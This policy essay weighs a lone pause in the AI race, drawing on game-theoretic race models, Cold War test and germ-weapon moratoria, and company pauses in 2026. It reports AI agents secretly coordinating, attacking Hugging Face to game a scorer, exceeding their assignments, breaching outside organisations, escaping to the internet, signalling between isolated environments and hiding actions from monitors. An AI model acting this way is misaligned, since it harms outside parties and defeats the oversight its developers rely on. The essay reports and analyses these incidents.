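Rivalry between superintelligences might not protect humans, because the AIs might find it easier to trust each other than to fight. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) explains why Yudkowsky expects them to strike a deal. Ideally, they would read one another's code, bargain, and adopt shared goals that gave each at least as much as it could have won through conflict. Such a deal would protect humans only if one of the parties wanted to protect them. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't go so smoothly, since an AI's values may not fit into an explicit formula, and another AI couldn't be sure the code it saw was genuine. Inspection would be harder still between AIs with different owners. OpenAI can examine its own models with every tool it has, but it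 has no reason to open them to a Chinese competitor's AI.

AIs might also cooperate without such abilities. A reader of the essay on alliances compares humanity to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two industrial nations off against each other. The nations compete, but they communicate better with each other than with him, and they see through the plan. European governments were rivals in the nineteenth century and still divided most of Africa largely by negotiation. Weaker parties do not always lose, though. Siam gave up some territory but stayed independent of the British and French empires, partly because each was content to have a buffer between them.

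AIs with incompatible goals might also be mortal enemies, since only one of them could remake the world to its liking. Humans might gain little from this. A war between superintelligences could kill everyone as a side effect, and if both sides could predict the winner, the weaker would do better to make a deal than to fight.

The hope that superintelligences would keep one another in check is more plausible if each obeys a different human owner. Two systems that obeyed the American and Chinese governments would oppose each other whenever those governments did. But this balance cannot replace alignment, because it depends on each system obeying its owner. It would also be harder to maintain than a balance among people. A constitution can divide power partly because no official can do much alone. A superintelligence could copy itself and work in many places at once, and its opponents would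 have to notice each attempt to expand.

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence of how AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, behave together. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security exercises and meant them to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned work to the rest. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

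Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would be useful to the group. More than 90 per cent of those already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, although their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised it was outside their assignment. A discussion on the forum LessWrong singled out one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious, but its refusal did not stop the attack.

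This is a warning for any developer that plans to have many copies of its model watch one another, but it is much weaker evidence about rival systems. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also made by OpenAI. They had similar tasks and a shared goal that cooperation helped them reach. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour. American and Chinese superintelligences would have different developers and different training, and their owners would want them to treat each other as adversaries.

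Even these closely related agents cooperated unevenly. Some complained that others had ignored requests to wait or overwritten their work, and the agents began signing their messages after one impersonated another by mistake. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. That suggests a common tendency, but not that agents from different companies have cooperated with each other.

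The investigators themselves faced the problem of using AI to check AI. They had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying but say they might not have noticed if it had.

### Two superintelligences, or only the rival's

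If the rival has built a superintelligence, whether the leader should want one too depends on the same questions about correlation and checks. The table uses the moderate's figures, in which the rival has a 40 per cent chance of losing control, the leader has a 30 per cent chance, and a rival's lasting rule counts as 0.3 times as bad as extinction. It assumes that if both sides keep control, neither dominates the other and they stay at peace.

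| Who has a superintelligence | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Only the rival | 0.58 |
| Both, with independent failures, and one escape is fatal | 0.58 |
| Both, but the leader loses control only if the rival does | 0.40 |
| Both, with independent failures, and a controlled AI can stop an escaped one | 0.17 |

If one escape is fatal and failures are independent, the leader's superintelligence removes the danger of a monopoly but adds its own danger of escape. In the 60 per cent of cases where the rival keeps control, the leader's risk *h* replaces the loss *x* from a monopoly. Both are 0.3 here, so the expected loss stays the same. A second superintelligence reduces it only if *h* is lower than *x*. A pessimist who puts *h* at 0.95 should want the leader never to build one. A moderate should want the leader to finish if it had used a pause to cut *h* to 0.1, because the expected loss would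 then fall to 0.46.

If failures coincide, or if a controlled AI can stop a rogue one, a second superintelligence is clearly better than leaving the rival with the only one. But this assumes lasting peace, which is optimistic, because two governments that each feared the other was about to pull ahead would have reason to strike first. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a war as bad as extinction whenever both sides kept control, the three losses for a world with two superintelligences would rise to about 0.66, 0.52 and 0.26.

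The leader may never get the choice, because a rival whose superintelligence gives it a decisive advantage can stop the leader from finishing its own. A pause that lasted too long will then have left the world with one superintelligence. If the leader can still catch up after the rival has finished, the rival's advantage was not decisive, so a monopoly was less likely and *x* should be lower. So someone who wants to race because second place means permanent defeat cannot also promise that an American victory would lead to a balance of power.

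Two governments that feared each other would also feel pressure to hand decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and neither could easily stop. A rival with no competitors could keep humans in charge of its army and economy without falling behind. But it would have little practical need to do so, and no foreign power could make it treat people well.

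## What do game-theoretic models say about pausing alone?

Two governments that fear each other will each adjust to what the other does. The earlier calculation left this out by treating the rival's chances of finishing and of losing control as fixed. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

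Opponents of a one-sided pause often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. They argue that a country can likewise win by racing if its rival pauses, and must race to avoid losing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but reject that case, partly because they think racing makes the rival more likely to race.

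Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, also called a trust game. It has two equilibria, one where both sides pause and one where both race. Both pausing is the better outcome, but they reach it only if each side is confident enough that the other will pause.

The distinction matters a great deal for a treaty, but a country whose rival is sure to race should race in both games. Self-interest justifies pausing alone only in a different game, where a country does better to pause even when its rival races.

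### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that many later ones draw on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions. If the winner skimped, it may cause a disaster for everyone. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does.

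More surprisingly, in *Racing to the precipice*, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another. Two teams that know they are evenly matched can see that a small sacrifice of safety might decide the race, while a team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell whether that sacrifice would help.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. In the original, the team with the best performance always wins. In the new version, a weaker team sometimes wins, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when luck has little effect on the outcome. Otherwise public knowledge helps, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks to catch up. This matters for any pause that inspectors verify, since they would probably also reveal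 who was ahead.

When luck plays no part, their formula for the leader's precautions is simple:

Leader's precautions = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Taking full precautions lowers performance by one unit. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how bad a state considers a safe victory by its rival, on a scale where disaster is 1. It is therefore the same as the monopoly weight *x*. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.45 takes half of the possible precautions, and the laggard takes a twentieth. If enmity is 0.3, a lead of 0.3 is enough for the leader to take every precaution. This result is close to Amodei's advice that democracies should slow down by about as much as their lead allows.

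Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either the winner's or the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care.

### When pausing alone pays

In *Racing to the precipice* and its successor, a disaster is never worse for a state than the worst kind of defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that Edward Roussel and six colleagues posted in May 2026, drops this assumption. It has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of the seven belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

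Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*, so *C* is the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. A winner that raced keeps control with probability *s*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85 based on surveys of researchers. A winner that paused always keeps control.

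The front-runner's lead is Δ (delta), and σ (sigma) measures how uncertain the race is. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability *P*:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

It should pause while its rival races if:

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1, where B = (1 − s) / σ

*B* is how much racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses. The same condition applies to the laggard, where *P* is the laggard's own chance of winning.

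When the winner takes everything, the threshold for pausing alone is the drop in a state's chance of a safe win divided by the drop in the risk of catastrophe. If two evenly matched states both race with σ at 0.1, each has a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe win, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one of them pauses, its chance of a safe win falls by 24.3 points to 18.2 per cent, while the risk of catastrophe falls by only 2.74 points to about 12.3 per cent. The state should therefore pause alone only if losing control would be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

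The table applies the same calculation to a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 and to its rival. These figures follow from the preprint's formulas but do not appear in the preprint.

| Who pauses | Chance of a safe win if both race | Chance of a safe win if it pauses alone | Risk of catastrophe if it pauses alone | Pauses alone if *C* is at least | Pauses with its rival if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
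| Front-runner | 75% | 62% | 5.7% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Level state | 42.5% | 18% | 12.3% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Laggard | 10% | 3% | 14.6% | 16.4 | 3.6 |

The front-runner in this model pauses so readily because its lead is larger than the ground it loses by choosing perfect safety. Pausing sets a state back by 0.15, so a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 stays slightly ahead. A real leader's lead may be too small for that. If perfect safety took two extra years, a lead of seven months would equal only about 0.04 on this scale, and the threshold would be 6.7, close to the threshold for a state level with its rival.

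### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues derive four "worlds" from these thresholds, each with different stable outcomes. In *Preemption*, both states race. In *Trust*, they may both race or both pause, as in the trust game. In *Subversion*, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.

Two evenly matched states are in Preemption if *C* is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. If one state has a lead of 0.2, there is no Trust range. Both states race if *C* is below 1.35, only the front-runner pauses between 1.35 and 3.6, and both pause above 3.6. The laggard would pause alone only above 16.4, but this threshold hardly matters because the front-runner pauses whenever *C* is above 1.35.

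These values of *C* can be converted into the monopoly weight used earlier:

x = W / (1 + C)

A person who puts *x* at 0.3 and thinks the winner takes everything therefore has a *C* of about 2.3. If both governments shared that view, a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 should pause even though its rival would keep racing. If neither state had a lead, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too.

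The thresholds are sensitive to the other inputs. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to about 2.2 for a state level with its rival, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. In the model, σ measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build a superintelligence at all, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds.

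The model uses *s* for both danger and speed, so a state that takes twice the risk also gains twice the head start. Raising the risk of racing from 15 to 30 per cent therefore makes pausing less attractive, and a level state's threshold rises from 8.9 to about 21. If the risk doubled without any gain in speed, the threshold would fall to about 3.1. Whether greater danger favours a lone pause thus depends on how much time the dangerous shortcuts save.

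Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards the worlds in which pauses happen, because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about *C*, because most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and people can worry more about AI without coming to believe that a disaster would be any worse relative to losing to China.

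### A pause that can still win

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a state that pauses keeps developing AI, slowly and with perfect safety, and may still finish first, although they describe pausing as "temporarily halting to maximize safety". All the safety that a lone pause adds comes from cases where that state finishes first. When the front-runner in the table pauses alone, the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to 5.7 per cent because the front-runner still wins 62 per cent of the time. Its rival's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent.

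If the front-runner stopped completely while its rival kept racing and was certain to finish, the risk would stay at 15 per cent and the front-runner would give up its whole chance of winning, so no value of *C* would justify stopping.

That changes if the rival might not finish. Suppose the rival has an even chance of finishing, and that otherwise nobody builds a superintelligence, an outcome the halting state considers no better than a safe defeat. A state level with its rival should then halt alone if *C* is above about 5.7. The threshold is about 10 for the front-runner and only 1.35 for the laggard, which reverses the order in the table. A slow, safe programme suits the front-runner, but the laggard gives up the least by halting because it was likely to lose anyway.

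A rival that was certain to win might also stop racing. Cutting corners would no longer improve its chances, so the model implies it should switch to safe development. The risk of catastrophe would then disappear, though the rival would still win. But this requires a rival that takes the danger seriously, believes the halt is permanent and has no other competitor. It also requires that a developer can make AI safe by taking more time, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for present methods.

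### If one racer is enough

The RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does not support restraint by one side. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build artificial general intelligence gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. A country at the baseline pace has a probability *q*, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* when the technology arrives, whoever built it.

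The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − q) × (A − B) > c

Otherwise it is a trust game. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *q* is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 1.6. With *c* at 1, each country prefers to accelerate whatever the other does. With *c* at 3, the expected payoffs are:

| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline pace | 6 | 1.4 |
| Accelerate | 4.6 | 3 |

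A country facing a careful rival should now be careful too, since that gives it a payoff of 6 rather than 4.6. Against an accelerating rival it should still accelerate, even if *c* were a hundred times larger, because it would incur *c* whichever it chose.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about the decision to wait or deploy. If everyone suffers the same catastrophe whatever they choose, the loss is part of every payoff and cancels out when a state compares its options, so even an enormous disaster does not deter anybody. Fear of disaster restrains a state only if holding back would make the disaster less likely.

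Roussel and colleagues reach a different answer because they assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence, so a careful winner prevents the catastrophe that a careless one might have caused. In RAND's model, a careful winner prevents nothing if its rival accelerated. RAND's assumption fits some of the dangers that *c* covers, such as misuse and instability between great powers. It fits loss of control only if the careful winner's AI can't stop the rival from building an unsafe one later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such later development.

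Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. In the example above, holding back while a rival accelerates would then be the better choice if the second racer added more than 1.6 to the expected cost. The disagreement about pausing alone therefore depends largely on whether a second racer adds danger of its own, which depends on how often the two sides' failures would coincide.

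### A leader that stops while it is ahead

The models so far allow each side only one decision, or the same decision repeated. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. In this model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, so a follower that races adds nothing to it until it catches up. Until then, the leader can keep the danger from growing by pausing alone, and the danger falls as safety research advances.

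In one pattern of behaviour in this model, called "pacing", the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far beyond what is safe, in which case both race. An early pause by the leader could therefore lead to a mutual pause, while a late one might not. But mutual racing can also be an equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology, and under some conditions it is the only equilibrium.

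The leader's pause loses its effect when the follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts that point at about 12 months for a follower that starts six months behind. That estimate mostly restates an assumption about how long catching up takes, and it agrees with the earlier table for a rival that falls to half speed. The danger may also be greatest when the follower catches up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if two states are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

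### "I stop if you stop"

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state level with its rival will pause alongside it if *C* is at least 1.6, but will pause alone only if *C* is at least 8.9. Between those values, the state won't pause alone, but it would keep a promise to pause if its rival did, provided it believed the rival would.

How confident a state must be that its rival will pause depends on *C*. With *C* at 2.3, which corresponds to *x* = 0.3, a state that is level with its rival should pause if it sees at least a 66 per cent chance that the rival will pause too. With *C* at 5, a 20 per cent chance is enough. So a government that greatly fears losing control can accept rather poor verification, while one that fears a rival's victory nearly as much as losing control needs good evidence. These figures are also computed from the preprint's formulas.

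All this assumes that the two states decide at the same time. If one can pause first, in full view of the other, the rival can respond to that pause. In the Trust world, the rival's best reply to a visible and lasting pause is to pause as well, so the first state can pause without already trusting the rival. In Preemption or Subversion, the rival's best reply is to race. The outcome therefore depends largely on how the rival views losing control, which the first state can only guess. Suppose the rival would certainly accelerate unless persuaded otherwise. In the RAND example with *c* at 3, restraint is then the better choice if it has at least a 35 per cent chance of persuading the rival to hold back.

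Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional pause can last if the game goes on for an unknown number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues examine the "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one cheats and then both accelerate for good. In the RAND example with *c* at 1, ignoring what the countries earn from their AI along the way, a cheater gains 0.6 if the technology arrives before the other side reacts. If it does not, both countries race from then on, and the cheater expects 1 less than if the pause had held. A country therefore gains on average by cheating only if the technology has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving within that round.

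A round is the time one side needs to notice cheating and respond, so faster detection makes a pause more stable. The pause is least stable near the end of the race, when a single breakthrough may decide the outcome before anyone can retaliate. This is a problem for people who want to wait and agree on a pause just before superintelligence. Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that theorems about repeated cooperation require players to observe each other's actions perfectly, a condition he says fails for AI. Imperfect detection weakens such a pause, but the example suggests that the pause can still hold if the end of the race is far enough away.

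The two sides can also trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

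### National interest and shared risk

A pause can reduce the danger to everyone and still be a bad choice for the state that makes it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with *C* at 5, two evenly matched states that race each have an expected payoff of −0.33. If one of them pauses alone, which here means developing slowly and safely, its expected payoff falls to −0.43, while its rival's rises to 0.08. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to 12.3 per cent, so the rest of the world also gains, though less than the rival.

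The rival gains about four times as much as the pausing state loses, so it could in principle pay for the pause and still gain overall. It is unclear whether governments would make or accept such a payment. Roussel and colleagues also concede that states are not single decision-makers. An American president faces an election every four years, and a party that wants to keep power may care more about avoiding a visible defeat in the race than about lowering the risk of catastrophe.

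These figures count only loss of control as a shared risk. If a rival that kept control of its AI had a 30 per cent chance of causing another existential catastrophe, such as a permanent tyranny, a lone pause by the front-runner would still lower the total risk from 18 to about 15 per cent, but a lone pause by a state level with its rival would raise it from about 28 to 33 per cent.

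## Have rivals slowed down when one side stopped?

In the RAND example, holding back first made sense only if it had at least a 35 per cent chance of persuading the rival to follow. Supporters of holding back first argue that a follower hurries because it fears the leader, so it will slow down once the leader stops. They also argue that a leader who has visibly given something up can reach an agreement more easily. The psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a Cold War strategy in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state would announce small concessions, carry them out on schedule, and make larger ones only if its opponent responded.

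Slowing down and signing an agreement are different things, and a rival may do one without the other.

### Germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins. He did not make either decision conditional on what the Soviet Union did. The army destroyed the stocks, and part of its main biological weapons laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre.

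After Nixon's decision, the Soviet Union stopped insisting that chemical and biological weapons be negotiated together. It accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon's decision probably helped, since the United States could hardly have signed while it kept an arsenal, but it wasn't the only cause, because Britain had proposed such a treaty before he acted.

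The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how scientists won over the leadership by arguing that Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's and that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president first admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

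The Soviets had good evidence that the Americans had stopped, but many of them still didn't believe it. Ken Alibek, who became second in command of Biopreparat and later defected, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. He joined after the expansion had begun, so his account is better evidence about the people who carried it out than about the leaders who ordered it. The FBI may have encouraged the mistake. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that it had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The treaty couldn't settle the matter because it provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

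Restraint by one side helped to produce an agreement but did not slow the rival down. It is less clear that restraint made the rival speed up, because the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s and the Soviets might have expanded it anyway to catch up in genetics.

States can easily hide work on germ weapons, as they can with AI. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a data centre that runs chatbots can also train new models. But Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear ones, so the United States lost little by stopping and the Soviet Union gained little by cheating. A country that stopped developing frontier AI, by contrast, would give up something it valued highly. That should make its sincerity easier to believe, but it would also lose far more if its rival carried on.

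### Nuclear tests

Nuclear testing offers more cases, because governments stopped first on several occasions.

| Who stopped first | What the other side did |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, March 1958 | The United States and Britain went ahead with planned tests, and Moscow resumed that autumn |
| United States and Britain, October 1958 | The Soviet Union tested in the first days of November, then stopped for almost three years |
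| United States, in the atmosphere only, June 1963 | The Soviet Union signed a treaty within two months that allowed only underground tests |
| Soviet Union, August 1985 | The United States tested more than 20 times, and Moscow resumed after 18 months |
| Soviet Union, October 1991 | The United States kept testing for almost a year, then stopped |

The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 was the longest of the Cold War. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks on a ban, provided the Soviet Union also refrained. Each side could tell fairly well whether the other was testing, because explosions in the air spread radioactive debris and explosions underground shake the earth. But neither could reliably detect small underground explosions or see preparations for a new series of tests.

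The moratorium weakened well before it collapsed. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, although it didn't. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviets complained that a Western ally was testing while they held back. In July 1961, as a crisis built over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would start again. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and later dissident, recalls in his *Memoirs* that he passed Khrushchev a note arguing against it.

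The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. It set off the first explosion on 1 September and more than 50 others in about two months, including the most powerful in history. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not begin its own large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. In a broadcast that March, President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

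The moratorium stopped nuclear tests while it lasted, but the arms race continued. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961, according to declassified government figures, because factories could keep building existing designs. A halt to training frontier AI models could fail in a similar way if developers used the time to build data centres and plan the next run.

In three of the five cases in the table, the other side did eventually stop. That share would pass the 35 per cent threshold, but five cases are too few to give a probability, and rivals mostly joined in when they had little to lose by stopping. In 1958 the Americans had just finished a large test series. In 1963 both countries could still test underground, and they had finished their big atmospheric series the year before. By 1992 the Cold War was over. In 1985, by contrast, the Reagan administration still wanted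 new warheads. It argued that the Soviets had hurried through their own tests before stopping, and it kept testing.

A lag in nuclear testing was also survivable because each side could already destroy the other. By 1961 the Americans had lost some months of data, but they recovered. If a rival finished a superintelligence during a comparable lapse in AI development, the leader might not get the chance to catch up. The leader would also have less warning, because no instrument can detect a training run from another continent the way a seismograph detects a bomb.

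### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI first paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It continued to train and test models on a smaller scale, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. It also expanded its monitoring, which needed about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August. Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

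Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Two close competitors thus held back in the same summer, but each had its own failures to repair, so the pauses may not have been reciprocal. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

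OpenAI began a broader pause on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to break out of its own systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and in one experiment they passed messages between isolated environments by exploiting tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI repaired what they found and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Its models now train on stored copies of web pages, with no connection to the live internet.

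Competitors had little time to respond to this pause, because OpenAI made it public around 25 September, about six days before training restarted. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the three weeks between the restart and its announcement, a rival relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause was still going on, and one that had stopped in sympathy would have been pausing alone.

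New models kept appearing. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). Neither is good evidence that a rival exploited the pause, because companies train models and plan launches well in advance, and Anthropic's launch came before the public knew about the pause. A response to the pause would show up in decisions about training, which outsiders cannot see.

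In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than either pause in training, but no competitor is known to have withdrawn a model in response.

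These events are a poor test of what would happen if the leader stopped for the sake of safety in general. Companies paused for days or weeks because of security failures. OpenAI intended to resume once it fixed the problem, and it didn't offer to stay stopped if others joined. A competitor without the same problem had no particular reason to stop, and Beijing had no reason to treat a repair at one American company as restraint by the United States. The lack of a matching pause in China is therefore almost no evidence of how Beijing would respond to a year-long national halt.

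### Matching words and matching action

The companies echoed one another's statements much faster than they matched one another's actions. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

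Altman's most concrete promise was about inspection. He pledged that OpenAI would let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Amodei had committed Anthropic to doing, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). A company can keep that promise without slowing its training. The promise could still matter, because rivals that cannot inspect each other's laboratories need someone else to do it. In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier that year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

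Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, but Anthropic's Karnofsky doubts this. Either way, they have a financial incentive to move quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and shares in AI companies fell in the week after the essay. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. That delay is costly, but it does not slow the company's research.

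According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Amodei and Altman had both said by early December that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had hurt his company's competitive position. If they are right, this is the closest AI rivals have come to matching each other's restraint. But the evidence is their own word, and both companies had security failures over the summer that might have slowed them regardless of what the other did.

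### Washington's answer

The US government did not follow the companies. Qi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that laboratories should answer for what they build but that the country had to stay ahead of China. At the end of that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on oversight inside the companies through internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

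At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it and would not allow such measures, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A few members of Congress do want restrictions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

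Nobody has tested the claim that a state will slow down if its rival does. Two American companies said they were slowing down, but Beijing could also see the American government promising to stay ahead and tightening its chip controls.

### How it looked from Beijing

Many Chinese commentators saw talk of slowing down as an attempt to hold China back. In the state-run *Global Times*, Qi quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma predicted that no company would "actually slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Asked about the slowdown debate, a Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition".

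The *Global Times* has an interest in presenting American motives this way, but Amodei's essay made it easy. The essay called for a slower pace, and also for tighter limits on chip exports to China and action against distillation. Those measures would lengthen the lead that his plan relies on, but to a Chinese reader they can look like the real purpose. The Soviet scientists who thought Nixon was bluffing had less reason for suspicion, because his renunciation came with no new pressure on Moscow.

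Export controls make it less likely that the rival finishes first, but they also make a one-sided pause look less like restraint, which is a serious problem. A government could try to address this by promising to relax some controls if China joined the pause. That would at least give Beijing a reason to find out whether the offer was sincere.

Chinese views had not softened by December, when several senior figures spoke at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, Free Press Journal reports. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI.

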